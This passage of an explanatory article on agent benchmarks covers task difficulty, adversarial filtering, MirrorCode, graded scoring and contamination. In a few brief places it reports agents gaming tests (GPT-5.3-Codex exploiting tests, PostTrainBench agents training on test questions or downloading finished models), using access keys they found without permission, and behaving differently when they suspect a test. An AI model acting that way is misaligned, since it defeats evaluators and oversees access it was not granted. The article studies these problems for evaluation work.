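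Withholding information makes a task faulty if nothing in the environment settles what the request means. In this task, "hitting the mark" could refer to the fill rate, the share of ordered goods that suppliers deliver, for which the company has a separate 85% target. A careful colleague might report both measures or ask which one the manager meant, but the verifier treats the 85% target as a trap. AutoGym checks that no other answer is equally defensible, and people inspected the tasks it kept, but this one still depends on a judgement about what the manager probably meant.

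The 85% target is also a distractor, a plausible but wrong piece of information that tests how carefully an agent checks what it finds. The same task has delivery records with an outdated category name and a results page that shows only the first 50 records. Distractors are easy to add because they don't change the reference solution, but they can look artificial. When a model rated the realism of AutoGym's environments, it took off points mainly for distractors that didn't fit naturally. Keren and colleagues' harder customers combine distractors with withheld details.

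The effect of a tighter budget depends on whether it limits the agent or the customer in the task. Giving the agent less time or fewer steps makes the score depend more on speed, which is useful only if the evaluator cares about efficiency. If the customer has less money to spend, the agent has to compare more options, which is a form of reasoning.

A task requires deeper reasoning when its choices depend on one another. Suppose a customer wants three appointments at a spa within a total budget, with a different therapist for each. Picking the best option for each appointment separately may exceed the budget or use the same therapist twice. With ten options per appointment, there are 1,000 combinations. An agent that can run code on the full list can check them all at once, while one that can only look up appointments individually has to plan. The difficulty therefore depends on the agent's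 tools as well as the instruction.

### Cosmetic difficulty

A task has cosmetic difficulty if it looks harder without requiring anything more of the agent. Long sentences, invented jargon and an elaborate backstory can make a simple look-up seem complicated. An evaluator can test for this by rewriting the instruction plainly, keeping all its requirements, and running the same agent on both versions. If the pass rate doesn't change, the extra wording didn't make the task harder.

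*AutoGym* claims that when a model writes a task in a single pass, the task's difficulty is mostly superficial and models of similar ability can solve it. The paper doesn't test this directly. The closest evidence is a comparison with Agent World Model, an earlier generator, but that generator also works in several stages.

AutoGym starts with a blueprint that sets out the correct solution, the data it requires and what the verifier will check. Separate settings control the pattern of reasoning, how much information is left out of the instruction and how many distractors the environment contains. In a harder reasoning pattern, the agent might have to use the result of one search in the next, or compare the same figure in two sources. The system then builds the environment and computes the answer by running the blueprint's solution on the finished data, which catches errors introduced during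 construction. It repairs tasks that fail its checks and drops those it can't repair.

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated tasks about office documents, spreadsheets and contacts. Two other models attempted each task eight times. *AutoGym* calls a task hard if a model's average score on it is below 0.30 and easy if that score is at least 0.80.

| Source of tasks | Tasks | Hard for Claude Opus 4.6 | Medium | Easy | Hard for gpt-oss-120b |
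|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 300 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 66.1% | 40% |
| Agent World Model | 217 | 4% | 6% | 90% | 9% |
| AutoGym, lower settings | 297 | 10% | 34.7% | 55.3% | 33.4% |
| AutoGym, higher settings | 280 | 39% | 10% | 51% | 70% |

The higher settings clearly raise difficulty, since they produced almost four times the share of hard tasks. But they changed the reasoning patterns, the withheld information and the distractors together, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. The lower settings may be better for measuring Claude Opus 4.6 itself, because they produced more than three times the share of medium tasks, which are the most informative about it.

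Before repairs, 57% of the 350 candidates from the higher settings (about 200) were hard for Claude Opus 4.6. After AutoGym corrected or removed faulty tasks, 280 remained, of which 39% (about 109) were hard. The repairs therefore reduced the number of apparently hard tasks by nearly half.

*AutoGym* argues that the gap between the two models is evidence that the remaining difficulty is real, because broken tasks would be equally hard for both. The gap supports this claim for the suite as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the 39% of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 usually fails, since a weaker model would also be expected to fail any broken tasks among them. The human inspection is better evidence that the difficulty of those tasks is real.

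### A generator and solver in a loop

In *General Agent* (2026), the company Prime Intellect describes its system for measuring difficulty while generating tasks. One agent writes a task and another tries to solve it. The writer begins with the simplest useful task, such as booking a massage at a spa, and creates the database, tools, verifier and reference solution. The solver then makes 20 attempts, and the system accepts the task if at least 80% of the attempts succeed.

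The writer then extends the task through four more tiers, each with a lower target pass rate. The nine available methods include conditional rules, stricter limits, a larger database, irrelevant tools, ambiguous requests and spelling mistakes, and the writer must use at least five of them across the tiers. If the pass rate misses the target, the writer revises the task and tries again. More than 1,000 copies of the writer ran in parallel for several days and produced 4,504 tasks in 1,040 settings.

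GLM-5.1 wrote the tasks and GPT-5 mini served as the solver. Prime Intellect later tested GLM-5.1 on the tasks as well.

| Tier | Target pass rate | GPT-5 mini | GLM-5.1 | Steps in reference solution | Database records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80–100% | 93% | 96% | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 60–80% | 76% | 93% | 8.7 | 23 |
| 2 | 40–60% | 60% | 90% | 13.3 | 240 |
| 3 | 20–40% | 41% | 86% | 17.2 | 323 |
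| 4 | 0–20% | 25% | 79% | 20.5 | 437 |

The loop made tasks that were hard for GPT-5 mini, though its average pass rates on the two hardest tiers were slightly above their targets. The tasks were much easier for GLM-5.1, the model that wrote them. It passed at least 98% of its attempts on at least half of the tasks in the hardest tier. Prime Intellect acknowledges that the collection leaves GLM-5.1 little room to improve and plans to start another round from the hardest tier, using a stronger solver.

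Chaining alone could explain most of GLM-5.1's decline. If it completed each step of the reference solution 99% of the time, its pass rates in the five tiers would be about 98%, 92%, 87%, 84% and 81%, close to the actual rates. GPT-5 mini's results don't fit a constant rate, since its implied success rate per step falls from about 97% in the easiest tier to 93.5% in the hardest. The extra constraints may be too difficult for the weaker model, or the loop may have kept tasks that happened to involve its particular weaknesses.

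Twenty attempts is also a small sample for sorting tasks into such narrow bands. A task with a true pass rate of 50% has about a one-in-four chance of a measured rate between 20% and 40%. Because the writer can keep revising a task until it meets its target, some tasks will meet it by luck and turn out easier when the solver tries them again.

The spa example shows how close a hard task can be to a faulty one. In the hardest version, a pregnant customer wants a massage with soft pressure. The obvious choice is the "Prenatal Massage", but the database lists its pressure as medium, so the correct answer is a "Couples Massage" with light pressure. GLM-5.1 passed only 22% of the time. The task tests whether an agent checks the data instead of relying on a service's name, but a human receptionist might also hesitate to book a couples massage for one person.

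For an easier version of the task, Prime Intellect describes the customer's limit as $195 but prints an instruction with a limit of $200. If the verifier enforces the $195 limit, an agent that spends $198 will fail despite following the instruction.

### Keeping what models fail

Adversarial filtering, which means choosing tasks because a model fails them, predates current AI agents. On Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, people tried to write questions that a particular model would get wrong, and other people checked the answers. Once developers had trained a better model, it became the next target. AutoBencher, a 2024 Stanford project, used a language model to search for topics and questions that were difficult for other models. The model writing the questions could use reference material that the tested models did not see.

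The main risk of keeping only the tasks that a model fails is that models also fail broken tasks. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate tasks are broken and impossible to pass, and a model passes 90% of the 90 sound ones. It fails the 10 broken tasks and 9 sound ones, so 10 of the 19 tasks kept, or 53%, are broken.

In general, if q is the share of candidates that are broken and p is the solver's pass rate on sound tasks, the broken share of its failures is

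q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − p))

| Solver's pass rate on sound tasks | Broken share of failures if 10% of candidates are broken | If 2% are broken |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 4% |
| 70% | 27% | 6% |
| 90% | 53% | 17% |
| 98% | 85% | 51% |

The problem therefore gets worse as solvers improve, even if the generator makes no more mistakes than before. If 2% of the generated tasks are broken and the solver passes 98% of the sound ones, about half of the filtered suite will be broken. The same effect is why OpenAI's audit of often-failed problems found so many faults. Models will look weak on such a suite, and evaluators may mistake its faults for a limit on what agents can do.

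Verifiers that accept wrong work can make hard tasks look easy. The solver passes these tasks, so the filter discards them, including some that would have been hard with a better verifier.

### Separating hard tasks from broken ones

Evaluators can reduce the problem by checking for broken tasks before filtering. In the example with the 90% solver, cutting the share of broken tasks from 10% to 2% before filtering lowers their share of the filtered suite from 53% to 17%. But evaluators then have to check every candidate, including the easy ones that the filter will discard.

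Reviewers have less work if the filter runs first and they inspect only the failures. They would look at 19 tasks instead of 100 and could still find all ten broken ones. Inspecting only failures would miss lenient verifiers, so reviewers should also inspect a sample of the passes. Inspection is slow for long tasks, where a reviewer may have to read hundreds of steps to see why an agent failed.

An evaluator can also keep only tasks with at least one genuine pass, which proves that a task is possible. But like the filters for training tasks, this rule discards the hardest sound tasks along with the broken ones. In Al-Haque and Johnson's data, the agent failed 50.2% of tasks at least once and never solved 32.5% of all tasks, so the rule would discard about two-thirds of the tasks the agent ever failed.

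More attempts would save some of those tasks, but it may take many. If an agent has a 5% chance of passing a task on each attempt, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one pass, and it takes 59 to reach 95%. Giving the agent a hint on some attempts, as WildAWM does, also makes a pass more likely, but a pass with a hint is weaker evidence that the task is sound.

When no agent passes a task, the best evidence that it can be solved is a skilled person completing it with the same instructions and tools. At $100 an hour, one attempt at a 20-hour task costs $2,000, and the person may fail too. Evaluators could save this check for a few of the hardest tasks, where the results matter most.

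Even if every task is sound, adversarial filtering is unfair to the model that did the filtering. Two equally good agents might each fail 200 of 1,000 tasks, with 100 failures in common. If the evaluator keeps the 200 tasks that the first agent failed, the first agent scores 0% and the second scores 50%, so the ranking depends on which agent the evaluator used as a filter. Running the first agent again would raise its score if some of its failures were bad luck, but not if they came from lasting weaknesses.

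Filtering with several models spreads the disadvantage among them, but it still favours any model that wasn't in the group. Evaluators can filter with models they don't intend to rank, although a ranked model from the same developer as a filter model may share its weaknesses. They can also keep a random sample of sound tasks that no model has filtered and check whether agents rank the same way on it. Many of those tasks will be easy, so the sample has to be fairly large to show a difference between good agents.

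## Task types whose difficulty has no fixed limit

An evaluator who keeps only the tasks that current agents fail will have to start again once better agents pass them. Frequent replacement also makes progress hard to follow. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined 57 reports that seven AI developers published with their flagship models from 2024 to 2026. Only a third of the agent results could be compared with results for the same developer's previous flagship. The rest used a different benchmark, version, subset or harness.

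Evaluators can make a suite last longer by using tasks they can enlarge, scores that keep rising after an agent beats the human reference, or problems that nobody has solved.

### Rebuilding whole programs

Tom Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that he wanted a type of task he could make harder without changing the set-up. His answer was MirrorCode, which Epoch AI and METR released in June 2026. The agent must write a new program that behaves exactly like an existing one. Existing programs range from simple utilities of ten or a hundred lines of code to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions.

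The agent receives the original program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run on any input but not read. It has no internet access and never sees the source code, so it has to work out the structure of the new program itself. It can run the example tests at any time without ending the attempt.

To pass, the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides 34% of the tests on average, because an agent that had all of them could store the expected outputs in a table instead of writing a working program. The verifier runs the agent's code in a separate container without the original program, so the code can't pass by calling it. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat, and none succeeded against the current version.

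The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, data tools, bioinformatics software, language interpreters, code checkers, and cryptography and compression tools. Epoch AI and METR published 22 of them and kept three private. An evaluator can ask for the same program in several programming languages, so the 22 published programs make 132 tasks in six languages.

In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, agents get far more time and computing than in most programming benchmarks, where an attempt often costs only $1 to $10. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

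### What agents have rebuilt

The best-documented case is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR estimate that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which would cost about $8,000 to $68,000 at $100 an hour. The saving is large, but its size is uncertain because nobody timed an engineer on the task and the upper estimate is more than eight times the lower.

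gotree still counts as unsolved if a solution must pass every test. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on a rarely used command for editing dates. This requirement becomes harder to meet as programs grow. If a program had an independent 0.1% chance of failing each of 2,001 tests, it would pass them all only about one time in seven.

When MirrorCode came out, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, at 56%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Epoch AI estimates that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Developers have released stronger models since June, so these scores are probably out of date.

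Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes results from the benchmark's paper. At least one attempt passed every test for 17 of the 25 programs, and the best attempt passed over 99% of the tests for four more. The hardest program was ruff, which checks and formats Python code. Agents also struggled with a mathematics package and a library that authenticates email.

The sources disagree about the largest programs. The Decoder reports that every model failed all of them. The paper, as Clark quotes it, says models successfully rebuilt some, including pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language. Both could be right, because the paper also describes gotree as successfully rebuilt even though every version failed a test.

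Epoch AI checked whether models had memorised the programs, since most models have probably seen the original code in training. Agents rebuilt several programs that the models showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some that the models did show signs of having memorised. Memorisation therefore can't explain all of the results, though Epoch AI says it may have helped.

### How far the family can grow

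Adamczewski had expected even the early tasks to be very hard, but agents mastered many of them before the release. At that stage, he said, the best agents could not yet complete the hardest programs, such as pkl, with about a billion tokens. By June, Claude Opus 4.7 had at least come close to completing pkl.

He thinks the precise specification helps agents keep working for so long. An agent that is unsure what the program should do can run the original and find out, and the tests show how much is left to do. It can keep making progress after the record of its work grows longer than the model can read at once, because the harness condenses the earlier parts. Few real projects begin with a finished program to copy, and METR staff doubt that such self-contained work represents most long jobs.

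More code may also make a task longer without making it harder. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected that most of the programs are collections of small, standard functions that an agent can write one at a time. This is plausible for gotree, which has 40 separate commands, but less so for an interpreter, whose parts have to work together. Size is a rough guide to difficulty anyway, since one target whose original code has 87,000 lines only selects and reorders columns in a table.

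Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs, which every model tested at launch could rebuild reliably, and allows 10 billion tokens per attempt, ten times the earlier limit for most programs. Its scores are therefore not comparable with the 56% from June. Evaluators who need harder tasks can add larger programs without designing a new kind of environment or verifier.

The time and money needed for testing limit how difficult these tasks can be in practice. At the pace of the 19-day attempt, a program 100 times as large would take more than five years and cost $260,000. Agents may become faster or divide the work, but an evaluator can't wait years for a score. The current leaderboard stops every attempt after seven days, which would have cut off the 19-day attempt.

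Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, suggests trying a few of the hardest planned tasks on agents before building the rest. If agents pass them, the evaluator has lost little work and still learned something about the agents.

### Tied scores and faulty tests

MirrorCode gives a program no credit for running faster than the original. Dong and colleagues argue that discarding such differences is a large part of why benchmarks saturate. They reanalysed published results from eight benchmarks and found that pass-or-fail grading gives too little information to rank similar agents and no credit for beating the reference.

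For the first problem, they examined the leaderboards of SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks. They divided each top ten into tiers, going down the ranking from the best agent and starting a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the top agent in the current tier. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench each had a single tier, and OSWorld-Verified had two, although only seven of its ten agents had results for each task. On all three leaderboards, no agent was significantly better than the one directly below it.

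In September 2024, the top ten agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and three tiers. Two years later, the top ten's scores spanned only 3.6 points. But each agent still failed some tasks, since none solved much more than 80% alone, although the ten together solved 91%.

Errors in the tests were larger than the gaps between agents. When other researchers checked the passing solutions on SWE-bench Verified with stricter tests, they rejected 17.7% of those from the median agent. The losses varied between agents by about 2 points, which matters because neighbours on the leaderboard were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

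Correcting the errors improved the ranking of the top 30 agents by reducing the leading tier from 23 agents to five. But it did little to improve the order of neighbouring agents. The correction reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had different scores, and removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. Evaluators should therefore report such agents as tied instead of ranking each one.

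### Credit beyond the reference

The other problem is that agents that beat the reference still receive only a pass. This is clearest in ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants look for the best solution they can find to an optimisation problem. The benchmark's contest scores divide its top ten models into three tiers. Dong and colleagues regraded the same attempts as pass or fail, with the median human contestant's score as the pass mark. Nearly half of all attempts had beaten that score, five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten models all fell into one tier.

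They made the same comparison on four other benchmarks: AlgoTune, where agents try to speed up numerical programs; SWE-fficiency, where agents try to speed up real software projects; MLE-bench, which uses machine learning competitions; and METR's task suite. The table shows the number of tiers among the best ten models on each benchmark, or among all seven for SWE-fficiency.

| Benchmark | Attempts that beat the reference | Pass or fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Credit beyond the reference |
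|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's suite | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | not available |

Extra credit for beating the reference helped clearly on ALE-Bench and slightly on AlgoTune. On SWE-fficiency, partial credit below the reference helped most, and on MLE-bench, pass/fail scores worked better than either kind of graded score. Extra credit is therefore useful mainly when many agents already beat the reference. How a benchmark combines its graded scores also matters. SWE-fficiency's official score is an average that depends mostly on failed tasks, and it put all seven models in one tier.

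### Why a higher pass mark doesn't last

When several agents tie by passing a benchmark, raising the pass mark only moves the point at which the benchmark separates agents. Suppose five agents reliably score 800, 1,200, 1,600, 2,000 and 2,400 points in a contest. These scores distinguish all five, but a pass mark of 1,000 separates only the weakest agent from the other four, which all pass. Raising the mark to 2,200 separates the strongest agent, but the other four then tie by failing.

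Real agents' performance varies between attempts, so a pass mark separates agents over a range of ability rather than at an exact point. Dong and colleagues tested this on ALE-Bench by comparing 46 models released by the end of 2025 with 95 later ones.

| How they graded each problem | Tiers in the earlier top ten | Tiers in the later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every problem |
|---|---|---|---|
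| Match the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Match the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass mark chosen to separate the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Graded score with credit beyond the reference | 2 | 3 | 0% |

No single pass mark separated the models within both the earlier and later groups. Setting a different mark for each problem, at a level that half of the earlier models reached, didn't help either. But giving each problem six pass marks and counting how many an agent met worked as well as the graded score, separating the earlier models into two tiers and the later ones into three. An evaluator could use that method when a continuous score is hard to define.

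This evidence comes from one benchmark with only 40 problems, so the difference between two tiers and three is uncertain. Dong and colleagues also had to estimate many of the models' release dates, though the result held for the 32 later models whose dates they could verify. They raised the pass mark on fixed tasks and did not test what happens when a new version of a benchmark also adds harder tasks.

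### A score that keeps rising

Their proposed score compares an agent's result with a baseline and a strong reference. Let J be the measured quantity, such as running time, with J_base for the baseline and J_ref for the reference. The score for one task is

s = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. The baseline gets 0 and the reference gets 1. An attempt that gives wrong output or breaks a safety rule also gets 0, however fast it is. The benchmark's result is the average over all tasks.

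Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, an expert's version takes 50 seconds and the agent's version takes 25. The expert doubled the speed and the agent quadrupled it, so the agent's score is log 4 / log 2, or 2. If the agent doubled the speed again, cutting the time to 12.5 seconds, its score would rise to 3. A version that takes 71 seconds gets about 0.5.

The logarithm follows from two requirements. First, the score should be the same whether time is measured in minutes or seconds, so it can depend only on the ratio to the baseline. Second, credit for successive improvements should add up, so an agent that doubles the speed twice should get twice the credit of one that doubles it once. The logarithm is the only continuous function that meets both requirements.

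A score that rose linearly with speed would let a few tasks dominate. If the expert made a program twice as fast and an agent made it 1,000 times as fast, the agent would get 999 points for that task. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks accounted for 79% of a linear score but 11% of the logarithmic one.

The maximum score of 3 per task stops a task from dominating the benchmark when the reference barely improves on the baseline. In one SWE-fficiency task, the expert made the program only 1.001 times as fast as before. Without a maximum, an agent that made the same program four times as fast would score nearly 1,400, and Dong and colleagues calculate that this task would account for a third of the benchmark's total score.

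Because the score has a maximum, it can also saturate. If many agents reach 3, evaluators can keep the task but have to find a better reference. They can't fix a task on which agents are already close to the best possible result, because even a much more capable agent could do only slightly better.

### Where there is nothing to measure

Some existing tests measure a useful quantity and then discard it. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query but records only whether it is fast enough to pass. Dong and colleagues changed the tests of 13 such tasks to print the measured quantity, then ran four models three times on each task, at a cost of about $115.

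Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on passes. All of their attempts passed a task to speed up investment portfolio calculations, but Claude Opus 5's typical solution was 10.9 times as fast as the starting program, while the others' were 1.3 times as fast. Over the whole set, the printed quantities separated only one of the three tied pairs, and that separation disappeared when Dong and colleagues compared only passing attempts. The experiment is stronger evidence of large differences on individual tasks than of overall differences between models.

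Most agent tasks have no such quantity. Dong and colleagues found one in 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, but in none of the tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified (30 tasks), OSWorld-Verified (30) and τ²-bench (20). With samples that small, as many as 10% to 15% of the tasks in each benchmark could still have one. For example, an agent asked to change a customer's flight either books the right one or doesn't. Work that evaluators grade with a rubric also has no natural measure of quality.

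Cost can be measured for almost any task. Token use data was available for six of the tied top-ten agents on Terminal-Bench, and average use per attempt differed more than sevenfold among them. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting cost separately. On ALE-Bench, a score that combined cost with quality mostly ranked agents by cost, and the ranking changed with the weights given to cost and quality.

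When scores can go higher, agents also have more to gain by cheating. Two attempts by GPT-5.3-Codex passed by exploiting the tests, and both printed suspicious-looking quantities. Evaluators should therefore inspect unusually good results before treating them as breakthroughs.

### Training another model

*PostTrainBench* (2026) applies a continuing score to AI research. Each agent receives a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and must improve the model's performance on a chosen benchmark. It does this through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant. The agent has ten hours and one powerful graphics processor to find or create training data, choose a method and run the training.

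*TrainExplorer* (2026), which presents a later agent for these tasks, lists four small base models and seven target benchmarks, including mathematics, programming, science and health questions. Pairing each model with each benchmark gives 28 tasks. The reference for each model is its official version, which the developer has post-trained.

In the results published with the benchmark, the best agent so far scored 23.2% overall, compared with 51.1% for the official models used as the reference. The comparison favours the official models, whose developers did not have to finish in ten hours on one processor. On a single target, though, an agent can already do better than the developer. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, more than that model's official version.

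These results date from March 2026. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several later systems that raised scores by improving the harness, for example by recording which training data had worked.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) points out that agents can score above 51.1%. But the score is an average of percentages, so it can't exceed 100%, and the small base models probably limit it to well below that. If agents approach the limit, evaluators can use a different base model or a harder target benchmark and keep the rest of the set-up.

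High scores on PostTrainBench also need careful checking because some agents trained on the test questions, downloaded a finished model instead of training their own, or generated data without permission using access keys they found. The first two methods could let an agent match the reference score without any skill at post-training.

### Problems nobody has solved

Epoch AI collects mathematical questions that people have tried and failed to answer for its benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems. Each question must have an answer that a program can check. For example, a mathematician might ask for an arrangement of numbers with a certain property that nobody has managed to construct. Someone can write a program that checks for the property without knowing how to find such an arrangement.

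The mathematicians who contribute problems also write the checking programs. Burnham says that the main difficulty is finding suitable problems and that AI systems are not very good at finding them. A problem must be unsolved, interesting and checkable, but many important questions ask for a proof or an explanation instead of an object that a simple program can test. The benchmark therefore covers only a small part of mathematical research.

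An agent that solves one of these problems has done what the people who tried could not. It can't have memorised a published answer, and evaluators don't have to ask how well the task represents real research, because the solution is itself a result that some mathematicians wanted. AI systems have already solved open problems outside the benchmark. Clark mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that solved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

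A few solutions are weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed on other open problems. Many experts have tried and failed to solve some of these problems for decades, while others have had little attention and may be fairly easy. A few solutions also don't rank agents reliably. If two equally good agents solve two problems between them, and each solution is equally likely to come from either agent, there is a 50% chance that one agent solved both.

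Failures are even harder to interpret, because an open problem has no reference solution and the object the agent is looking for may not exist. Solving an open problem can therefore show that an agent has a remarkable ability, but failing to solve one can't show that it lacks that ability. Once someone publishes a solution, the problem becomes an ordinary task, and later models may have seen the answer in training.

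### Relaxing one of four constraints

According to Epoch AI, the usual reasoning benchmark had four features: it used only text, an expert could finish each task within hours, the answers were easy to grade, and human experts did better than AI. Epoch AI considers that combination obsolete and advises benchmark builders to drop at least one of the four. MirrorCode uses longer tasks, while open problems and scores beyond the human reference drop the requirement that experts outperform AI. All three approaches keep automatic grading.

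Moving beyond text-only tasks is probably the option that takes the least work. At a meeting, Epoch AI staff laid out and labelled the pieces of an IKEA product, then asked models to find the step in the manual where each piece first appears. The best models scored about 40%, and informal trials suggested that a person could finish in well under half an hour. One person can still make an interesting benchmark of this kind in a week. But Epoch AI also says that models' visual reasoning is improving quickly, so such benchmarks may not stay hard for long.

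Longer tasks don't guarantee a lasting benchmark either. On one test of tracking information in very long texts, Claude Mythos scored 80% when earlier models had scored below 40%. Epoch AI expects more from long series of strategy games, in which an agent has to learn from one game to the next as people do.

Evaluators can choose from the widest range of work if they don't require tasks to be easy to grade, and they can sometimes use existing judges. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. Epoch AI suggests that agents could also compete for a best-paper award or try to publish in a law review. Such contests already have standards, which can rise as the entries improve. But judges have limited time and many contests run only once a year, so an evaluator might get a single result where an automatically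 graded suite would give hundreds.

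## Keeping the test separate from training data and from the model that wrote it

A task can be solvable, correctly graded and hard, and still give a misleading score because the agent has some earlier connection with it. This could happen in four ways to the flight change for Dana Reyes, the invented airline customer:

- The task was in the training data. The agent has already seen Dana's request and the answer, flight 318.
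- The agent trained on other tasks from the same generator. It has never seen Dana's request, but it has practised thousands of flight changes with the same tools, policy and kinds of trap.
- The model under test, or a close relative, wrote the task. Dana's request then uses wording and reasoning that come easily to the agent.
- The agent recognises the task as a test. It waits for Dana's clear yes because it suspects that someone is checking, though it would skip that step with a real customer.

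### Tasks that leak into training data

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines contamination as exposure to evaluation material before testing. Once a task is public, its text, tests and solution can end up in a model's training data or in the search results an agent reads. A developer who checks every new version of an agent against the same suite also gradually fits the agent to that suite, even without training on any of its tasks.

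Contamination is clearest when a model can recite test material from memory. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact problem details for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models on 20 question-and-answer benchmarks. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the next questions in the test set, in order and with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including the reference solutions and a spelling mistake in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval.

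When the researchers marked every recited example as wrong, ERNIE's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and the model dropped from first place to last. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The adjustment is harsh, because ERNIE could presumably have solved some of the recited problems without having memorized them. But it also misses any example that a model learned from but can't repeat word for word.

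Agent tasks show signs of the same problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker in which Kimi K3.1 stated rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden tests in 23% of its attempts, although its instructions didn't contain them. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When a task file contradicted such a rule, K3.1 still followed the hidden test's rule. A model that had only guessed the rule would probably have followed the task file.

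In a replication with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a judging model found possible hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. Some of these may be good guesses. One task is to write a harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Choirs have fairly standard ranges, so musical knowledge could explain part of that answer.

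### Private, fresh and rewritten tasks

Evaluators can keep their tasks private, use tasks that are newer than the model's training data, or rewrite old ones.

Keeping tasks private is the most direct protection, but there is little evidence of how much it changes scores. The closest evidence is that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by about 40% when METR left out its public tasks, and most of that drop came from five tasks. Private tasks can leak too. An evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers sends the developer every instruction.

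*FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover published research findings, checked for contamination by comparing scores on papers from before and after each model's training cutoff. GPT-5 scored 61.8 out of 100 on easy older papers and 61.6 on easy newer ones. It did better on older papers of medium difficulty (38.6 against 31.7) but worse on hard ones (18.2 against 22.5). The comparison gives no sign of a consistent advantage from contamination. But it splits only 40 tasks into six groups for each model, and the margins of error often exceed 10 points, so it could have missed a sizeable effect.

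Grouping tasks by difficulty is important because newer tasks may be harder, and an evaluator could mistake the resulting drop in scores for a sign of contamination. New tasks also stay out of training data only until the next training run, which is one reason for monthly updates like those planned for SWE-bench-Live.

Rewritten tasks have produced the largest measured drops in score. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, for instance by requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the rewritten ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%.

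Memorization may not explain all of that, because the changes may also have made the tasks harder. The researchers could have measured any added difficulty by testing a model trained before the original tasks were published, but they didn't. Even so, rewriting tasks is an easy way to find out whether a high score depends on details of the originals.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, warns that agents can also raise their scores on old public bugs by looking up the known fix online during the test.

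### Training towards METR's topics

A developer can raise a score without seeing the test tasks if it knows their topics. In 2025, the best models' time horizons were mostly between one and four hours, and a critic of METR pointed out that its suite had only 14 tasks of that length. METR had published descriptions of the HCAST tasks, and many in this range were cybersecurity competitions or machine learning exercises, so a developer could commission similar tasks and train on them. Each extra success among the 14 would raise the pass rate in that range by 7 percentage points.

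Developers have commercial reasons to train on programming and cybersecurity, and the critic didn't accuse them of aiming at METR's chart. But the training affects the measurement the same way as if they had.

Defenders of the chart replied that the trend goes back six years and that other sets of tasks show similar exponential growth. This evidence supports the trend more than it supports any single model's horizon. The other sets of tasks also don't settle the matter if they test programming too, since developers concentrate their training there.

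Targeted training produces real skill. An agent that has practised on cybersecurity competitions is better at them, and someone who wants to know whether it can break into a network should take its score seriously. But the score misleads people who treat it as evidence about kinds of work that developers haven't trained for. The tasks METR later added to its suite help with the shortage of tasks, but they don't remove this problem if the topics stay the same.

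### Practising on the same generator

Training on generated tasks has a similar effect, which Szot and colleagues measured by training Qwen3.5 models on successful attempts at SynthAPI's tasks. They tested the models on 100 new SynthAPI tasks, set in four apps the models had not seen, and on three benchmarks built separately from SynthAPI. The table gives success rates before and after training on the full collection, for models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

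| Test | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
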